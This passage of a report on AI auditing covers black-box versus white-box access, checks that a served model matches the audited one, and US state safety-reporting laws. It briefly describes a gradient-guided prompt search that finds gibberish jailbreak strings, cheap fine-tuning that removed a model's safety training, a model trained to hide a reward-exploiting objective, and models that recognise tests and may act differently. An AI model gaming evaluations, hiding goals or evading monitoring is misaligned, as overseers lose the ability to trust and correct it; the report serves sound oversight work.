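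| Documents and staff | Methods, code, data, internal test results, interviews | Tracing a fault to a dataset or a decision, choosing better tests | The model's behaviour, unless the auditor can also query it |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who can only send prompts is bound to miss important faults. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so they choose those they think relevant and will probably miss a failure that only a strange string of characters triggers. They also can't examine the parts of a product separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it, and an auditor who sees only the refusal doesn't know what would happen if the filter failed. A developer that knows the test questions can also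 train the model to answer those correctly without fixing the underlying fault.

An auditor who has the weights can run a more powerful search. For each token in a prompt, the auditor can calculate which replacements are most likely to raise the probability of a forbidden answer, try the best ones, keep the one that works and repeat. After a few hundred rounds, the prompt may contain a string of gibberish that gets the model to comply and that a person would be very unlikely to find by hand.

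Auditors can also train a model a little further to find out what it can still do when it doesn't refuse. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on only ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. They used a training service that OpenAI sold to customers, which shows that a developer can permit this kind of test without handing over the weights.

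In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic compared levels of access. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting errors in the programs that score its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective, partly by searching the data. The fourth could only query the model and failed. Four teams are a very small sample, and a planted objective may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, but the result supports Casper and colleagues.

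*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum that every audit should include. Queries give evidence about the system itself rather than its developer's account of it. An auditor can ask new questions instead of relying on old records, and can use the same tests on models of any design. These are good reasons never to accept an audit based on documents alone, and Casper and colleagues are unlikely to object, since they want auditors to have more than queries. The paper also claims that black-box results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice, which is less convincing now that models have become better at noticing tests.

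Casper and colleagues also want audit reports to state the auditor's access and methods. A finding of no dangerous behaviour offers little reassurance if the auditor only queried the model for a week, and much more if the auditor spent a month with the weights, the training data and the engineers. Without those details, a buyer can't tell which kind of audit was done.

### Security, secrecy and the proposed remedies

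The risk of theft gives developers a serious reason to limit white-box access. If a rival firm or a hostile government copied a frontier model's weights from an auditor's computer, it would have the model and could remove its safeguards. Companies also worry about trade secrets, since an auditor who has read the training code at one developer may later work for another. In 2021, while lobbying on the AI Act, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

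"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" proposes technical, physical and legal safeguards. As a technical safeguard, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let the auditor run any procedure on them remotely. The auditor can send in the search program described above and get the results back, but can't copy the weights. This gives the auditor nearly all the benefits of white-box access, though the auditor has to trust that the servers are running the model the public uses. A physical safeguard would be a secure room, possibly on the company's premises. The legal safeguards are confidentiality duties like those accountants already accept.

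These measures deal with the objection about theft quite well. The problem of secrecy is harder to solve, because an auditor under a confidentiality agreement may know exactly why a model is risky but be unable to tell anyone else the reasons.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose an auditor runs n independent tests and sees no failure. If the model really fails at a rate p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, the auditor sets this probability to 5% and solves for p:

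(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an audit finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of tests, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 1 in 1,000. If people use the product a million times a day, the tests are still compatible with up to 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, but these tests can't show that.

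A fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses would cause about 100 failures a day in a product used a million times a day. An auditor who runs 3,000 tests has only a 26% chance of seeing it.

To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor needs three million clean tests. At 30 seconds per answer, a person would need 25,000 hours to read them all, or more than twelve years of full-time work. Auditors therefore often use another model to judge the answers, but that model also makes mistakes. If it detects only half of the failures, the bound doubles, and 3,000 apparently clean tests cannot rule out a failure rate of 1 in 500.

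The formula holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand rewordings of ten questions provide little more evidence than the ten questions alone. A help-desk model that passes tests with neatly written queries may still fail when customers misspell words and leave out the main fact. A failure rate measured in ordinary use also does not apply to attackers, who will search for a rare prompt that works and then send it repeatedly.

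Another assumption is that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Many recent models recognise tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one test. OpenAI also finds that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. But if it does, 3,000 tests without a failure put an upper limit only on its failure rate when it suspects a test.

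Auditors can respond to test recognition by studying records of real use, which requires access to the company's logs. They can also suppress the internal activity linked to recognising a test and see whether the model behaves worse, which requires access to the weights. Test recognition therefore strengthens the case for giving auditors more than query access.

### METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026

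Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access in the autumn of 2026 for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received permission to try those models.

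METR published its findings on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, but called that estimate substantially uncertain. On a composite of benchmarks, METR measured a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Its conclusion of "about twice" therefore depends partly on evidence that readers can't see.

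Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The assessment includes a table of what METR could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of it, the missing items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

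The public still learned something from the audit that it could not have found out otherwise. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic had acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the speed-up could plausibly be above two. METR could compare both versions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

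Anthropic said it made the redactions because the material could help other developers go faster. A committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions in late November. In a letter of 4 December, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Anthropic's reason for keeping the evidence from competitors is plausible, since details of what speeds up training would be valuable to them, but the letter does not explain why members of parliament could not see the evidence in confidence. A second evaluator under the same confidentiality terms as METR could also check METR's reading, with little risk to Anthropic's secrets.

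The redactions also hide evidence that evaluators need from one another. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature while there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. On this view, evaluators are still working out how to judge, and they need to see one another's evidence to do it. An accountant's short opinion is useful because thousands of other accountants would apply the same rules to the same books, but METR has no such rules to rely on.

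METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it received free use of the company's models. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, which gives even an unpaid evaluator a reason to soften its criticism.

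Interviews are useful only if employees feel able to speak. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI says that the three broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. They reject this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without the records of OpenAI's investigation. Written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator, agreed before an audit starts, would make such a dispute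 less likely.

### New York City's compulsory audits

Anthropic invited METR in, but some outside audits are compulsory. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which forbids employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Most of these tools score or rank applicants and are much simpler than a chatbot, but the law is the best-studied example of compulsory algorithm audits.

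The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two. Suppose a tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women for interview. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the ratio for women is:

30% ÷ 40% = 0.75

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 still meets the audit requirement, although it may be sued under other laws. The law also doesn't require the audit to cover age or disability.

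Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Someone who finds no report can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt, because the city's rules cover only tools that carry decisive weight in a decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have found a reason not to publish them.

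Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had not created an effective audit regime. Auditors had trouble getting data, and people in the field disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

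The calculation was easy, but the law failed because employers could decide whether it applied to them, and the city rarely checked. A law requiring audits of language models could fail in the same way if, for example, it covered only "high-risk" uses and let each company decide whether its own use qualified. Requiring companies to file a short statement when they consider themselves exempt would at least give inspectors something to check.

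### Legal protection for uninvited researchers

Outsiders find many faults by testing products without the company's permission. University researchers and journalists can choose their own questions and publish what they find, but they take risks that an invited auditor doesn't. Terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, though a safety test may require them. In early 2024 the image company Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen, who was showing that its product could reproduce frames from well-known films. In the same period, OpenAI told a court that the *New York Times*, which was suing it over copyright, had "hacked" its products with deceptive prompts.

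It is unclear how far American law protects outside auditors. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes unauthorised access to computers. The Supreme Court narrowed that statute in 2021, and in 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But a test for racial bias or invented medical advice may not count as security research, and the department's policy doesn't stop a company from suing. Copyright law also forbids breaking technical locks. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI, largely because it thought the obstacles researchers described came from other sources, such as terms of use.

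Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting faults. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to close their accounts, or lets an independent body decide who qualifies. The technical safe harbour matters more in daily work, because lawsuits against researchers are rare, while closing an account ends a study at once.

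Criminals could claim to be researchers to gain the safe harbour's protection. The proposal addresses this partly by having universities or other trusted bodies vet applicants in advance, and by protecting only people who report dangerous findings responsibly. Researchers under a safe harbour still have only black-box access and whatever a company sells to everyone. It therefore cannot replace an audit with access to logs and staff, but it does open testing to people the company would never have invited.

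### Standards and independence for auditors

Anyone can call themselves an AI auditor, whereas an accountant who audits a public company needs a licence and answers to an oversight body. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, recommended similar arrangements for AI, including accreditation and a board to supervise auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, defines four assurance levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a particular system. At the highest, auditors work continuously and use methods that would work even if the company tried to deceive them. These levels would help buyers tell audits apart, because the word "audit" is now used for anything from a week of queries to a long investigation inside the company.

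Companies have begun to make voluntary commitments to outside evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces employee-like access for METR and names two further evaluators, the non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, and it mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The company still chooses its evaluator. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, Scott Singer and colleagues conclude that the state will need to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment.

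Lawmakers could copy the rules on auditor independence in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for a yearly audit. The auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, may not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. But the platform still picks and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be rehired the next year has a reason to be lenient.

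An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked greatly affects whether they report honestly. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors typically reported readings just below the legal limit, even when the true figure was well above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

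A regulator could do much the same with AI developers by charging them a levy and assigning auditors from an approved list. Compiling that list would be difficult because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and several of those depend on developers for access, computing power or future contracts. Repeating measurements is also harder than in Gujarat, where a second inspector can take another sample from the same chimney. A developer may replace a model within weeks, so the regulator would have to require developers to keep audited versions available.

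## Checking that the disclosed model is the one in use

Even if a developer keeps the audited version of a model available, customers need to know that this version is answering them. They usually reach the model through an API, a connection over which their software sends a prompt and gets text back. The company could switch to a smaller model at busy times, or run a quantised copy, which stores each weight with fewer digits. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that it could also shorten conversations, reduce reasoning budgets or reuse answers to similar earlier questions. Any of these changes would save the company money and be hard for a customer to detect from a single answer.

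The system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company puts before a conversation, can also change while the weights stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on X with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A model card that described only Grok's weights would have been equally accurate before and after each change.

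### Comparing samples of answers

A large set of answers is better evidence of which model wrote them than a single answer, because a model can answer the same prompt in many ways. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers to the same prompts from a service and from a reference copy of the model, which they ran from the published weights. They then used a two-sample test to estimate how likely a difference as large as the one they observed would be if both sets came from the same probability distribution.

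Their test lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. If M is the average number of matches between two answers, the distance between the reference R and the service S is:

D = M(R, R) + M(S, S) − 2 × M(R, S)

Suppose two reference answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two answers from the service match at 14, and a reference answer and a service answer match at 10. Then D = 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If the two distributions were the same, D would be close to zero. To find out whether 6 is unusually large, the tester randomly splits all the answers into two groups, recalculates D, and repeats this a thousand times. If fewer than 1% of the splits give 6 or more, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

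With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% in simulations, so it caught a typical alteration about three times in four. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights. Perplexity's version of one model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed.

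A failed test does not prove fraud. Honest providers also change the distribution of answers by setting the amount of randomness, penalising repetition or adding default instructions, and they usually don't document these choices. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that allows for them. It measures how improbable each answer is under the claimed model, corrects for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the answers that remain very improbable. A provider that sends one request in ten to a cheaper model produces a few of these outliers.

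With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, this test detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. After the testers set the test by Gao and colleagues to tolerate the same variation among honest services, it detected none of these substitutions on short answers. But the new test failed completely in one set-up, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform.

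Outsiders can't run a closed model, so they have to use the developer's own API as the reference. This works for checking gateways, which resell access to many developers' models. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, trained software to recognise 24 models by their answers and tested it on ten commercial gateways. The software identified 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service as GPT-5. At three of the nine gateways that sold GPT-5, it identified fewer than half as GPT-5, and at the worst only 13%. When a gateway replaced 30% of its answers with those of a sufficiently different model, the method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%.

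Testers can also check whether a service has changed over time. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each reported for the first token of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI. When they asked about earlier suspected changes, two hosting companies declined to give details, and xAI and another host did not reply. The method costs about 14 cents a year per service, but only 23% of the services they could reach on the gateway OpenRouter report these probabilities, and testers can't use it to tell new weights from new hardware.

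All these tests work without the provider's cooperation, which is their main strength. But a provider that recognises the test prompts can send them to the disclosed model and everything else to a cheaper one.

### Committing to a model with a hash

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value. With the common function SHA-256, "hello" gives a value that starts with 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that starts with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 value. A developer can therefore publish a model's hash to commit to the model without revealing it.

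Suppose an auditor finishes testing a model in March, hashes its weights and prints the value in the audit report. In October an inspector hashes the file on the company's server. If the values match, the weights are identical. If they differ, something has changed, but the hash doesn't show how much. The auditor should also hash the system prompt and filter settings, or the company could change them without being detected. If the prompt is short and secret, the company should add a long random number before it is hashed, so that outsiders cannot test guesses at the wording against the hash.

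A matching hash shows that the company has the audited file, but the server could still be running a different one. Customers also have to trust the inspector, because they can't hash a closed model themselves.

### Proving which model gave an answer

A cryptographic proof can link the published commitment to a particular answer. It works because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Language models spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a company claims that A × B = C, where each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the calculation the ordinary way takes a billion small multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column r of 1,000 numbers and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes only three million. If even one entry of C is wrong, the two results almost always differ.

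Proof systems extend these random checks to the whole path from prompt to answer. A zero-knowledge proof also masks the numbers, so the checker learns that the calculation is correct but nothing about the weights. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced such a system, FlashProve, which the company released as open source. The same month, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presented a system that does not hide the weights but covers longer texts. The table combines Solberg's figures for both systems with the cost that Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives for FlashProve.

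| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion weights |
| One proof covers | By default, one token after a text of 1,024 tokens | A whole reply, in texts of up to 16,384 tokens |
| Work compared with running the model | 70–95 times | 41–50 times |
| Size of proof | About 19 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
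| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two multiples use different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and costs 6.4 cents. A bank could afford that for a disputed loan decision, but a chatbot company couldn't for every message.

A larger difficulty is that both systems' proofs apply to a modified model. Ordinary models calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and with the other requests being processed, so the same prompt doesn't always give the same numbers. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so both systems convert the model to whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B ranks the same next token highest as the original does at 86.3% of positions. On two standard benchmarks, its versions of two newer Qwen models score within 1.7 points of the originals,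 so the conversion loses little quality. But the guarantee helps customers only if the company serves the whole-number version, and an audit of the original doesn't automatically apply to that version.

Song proposes checking random samples of the served model's calculations, allowing for rounding, without changing the model. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would take about 6.6 times as much work, and even at the default settings, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds.

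Customers who rely on these proofs have to trust the cryptography and the software instead of the provider's word. FlashProve's developers used the proof checker Lean to prove the security of its protocol, but only tested the programs that implement it. Somebody also has to confirm that the committed model is the audited one, which is a good reason for auditors to print the commitment in their reports.

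### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware requires far less computation. A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer sealed off from the rest of the machine, including its owner's other software. When the environment starts, the chip hashes the program loaded into it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hash with the published one. If the loaded program also checks the hash of the weights, this attestation covers the model as well.

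Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4–8% loss in throughput on NVIDIA's H100 processors. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report a loss of 1–3% on the newer B200 with a careful set-up, but 30–40% with standard software settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so an independent measurement would be welcome.

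The customer now has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that read secrets from side effects such as timing. NVIDIA's white paper on the H100 excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from its guarantee, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. This exclusion matters because the company that might want to cheat may also have the chip in its own building. Anthropic acknowledges that, in its design for protecting customers' data, the decision to trust a machine "ultimately rests on the keyserver", the computer that releases the decryption keys. Anthropic is exploring keyservers run by other parties, which would make the arrangement more convincing to outsiders.

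### Audit trails and version numbers

Proofs and attestations show what ran, but an investigator also needs to know who changed it and why. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank has to find out which version was in use that day, with which prompt template and settings, and who had approved them. In many companies this information is scattered across configuration files, software logs and emails. Ojewale and colleagues propose a single ledger that would record approvals and exceptions alongside technical changes. Staff and software could add entries, but nobody could change old ones unnoticed.

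A common way to make tampering evident is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entry n)

If someone backdates the approval in entry 40, its hash changes, and the hashes of all later entries no longer match. A company that controls the whole ledger could recalculate them, so it should regularly give the latest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor. The chain still can't show that an entry was false when it was written or that an event was never recorded.

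Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, but the Digital Omnibus postponed this and other duties. The public usually sees only version numbers and change logs. A version number is most useful if it changes whenever the company alters anything that affects the answers, including the system prompt, the filters and the quantisation level. Both developers and hosting firms need to publish change logs, since most of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues suspected were at hosting firms.

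### Research that others cannot repeat

Silent changes are a particular problem for researchers, who increasingly use language models to classify speeches, news articles and survey answers. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) discusses a 2024 study in which Christopher Barrie, Alexis Palmer and Arthur Spirling repeated the same classification tasks over several months. The labels varied enough to affect the statistical significance of later results. Labels from a locally installed Llama model varied less than those from human coders.

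Some of this variation is random, so Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend running a task many times and reporting the spread of the results. A replication succeeds if it finds the same spread. But if it fails with a hosted model, nobody can tell whether the original finding was wrong or the company had changed the model. The company may also have withdrawn the old version. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera prefer open-weight models for this reason, since a researcher can save the exact file and share it.

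Some researchers can't be sure which model they used. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 187 papers that relied on "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer access to models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developers don't sell it. They tested 24 services from three of these resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. They note that a failed check can support a suspicion that the model was substituted but can't prove it. On a test of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. Four of the 17 resellers they identified have since closed, so nobody can repeat the work that relied on them.

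### The right model can still be wrong

Suppose the bank in the mortgage case had a complete audit trail and a valid proof for every answer. The investigators might then establish beyond doubt that the approved model, under the approved instructions, recommended the unsuitable mortgage. They could rule out a secret substitution and ask why the bank had approved the model. But the model would still give the next customer the same bad advice, again with a valid proof.

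Song also says that the proofs do not guarantee that outside information is true. If a chatbot reads an outdated interest rate on a web page and calculates with it correctly, the proof is valid even though the advice is wrong. Verification lets customers apply an audit's findings to the service they use, but the model still has any faults the audit missed.

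## Safety and incident reports required by law

Anthropic chose to invite METR in, and xAI could ignore the researchers who asked about changes to its models. Since 1 January 2026, however, California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans, report on each new model and tell the state about dangerous incidents. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the EU imposes its own duties on developers of the most powerful models.

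### Who has to report in California

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers general models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb puts the training of a language model at about six operations per weight for each token of text. For a model with 200 billion weights and 50 trillion tokens:

6 × 200 billion × 50 trillion = 6 × 10²⁵ operations

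This model falls below the law's computing threshold, but the law also counts later training. If the developer uses another 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train the model by rewarding good answers, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. Outsiders can seldom calculate this total, because few leading developers publish how much computation they use for training.

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad legal definition of frontier AI burdens fairly harmless models. A fixed computation threshold also becomes outdated as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year and must aim for ones that people other than the developer can verify.

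Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report with each new model and report incidents, but the law's penalty clause covers only the large ones. A start-up with billions in investment but no revenue would therefore have to report an incident, but would face no fine under that clause for failing to report it.

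### What the public sees and what only the state sees

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, its plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

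The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights. The law leaves the danger level and the safeguards to the company but requires it to follow its own framework, and the state can seek a fine if it doesn't. The possible fine gives the company's promises some force, but it is also a reason for a cautious legal department to keep them vague. If the company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

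A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outsiders took part, though they may lawfully report that no outsiders did. A system card that contains these items meets the requirement.

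Only the state learns about risks from models that a company uses internally. These risks are important because developers often use their strongest models for research before they sell them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the company sends a summary of any assessment of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must restrict access to staff who need the information, and the public can't obtain the summaries under the state's public records law.

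A company may redact information from the documents it publishes when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

### Which incidents count, and how fast

A developer must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
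- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it

The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

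This list is narrow. If a hostile government copied a frontier model's weights, SB 53 would not require the company to report the theft until somebody was hurt. Deception is the only item that can trigger a report before any harm occurs, and the company makes the first judgement about whether the deception has raised the risk enough to require one. Members of the public can also submit reports, though few would see such an incident. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised totals each year, starting in 2027.

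### Penalties and whistleblowers

Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can sue to recover. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.005% of that revenue. Such a company may worry more about bad publicity or a lawsuit from investors.

The state has few ways to learn what happens inside a company, so it depends on employees to report problems. SB 53 forbids developers to punish or silence staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

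The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The employee must also report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate, so reports to journalists and outside evaluators are not covered. This gap matters because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, and one of them says the complaint against him concerned communication with METR, an outside evaluator.

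### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its entire text with California's. The compromise adopted most of California's wording. Hochul had also proposed the 15-day deadline, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), but legislative leaders secured a 72-hour deadline and a duty to report as soon as a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

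Illinois followed on 6 July. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The table draws on SB 53, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds, ten framework topics and four kinds of incident.

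| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Company registration 2027, framework and audits 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a finding or reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
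| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Register of companies and their main owners | No | Yes | Yes |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
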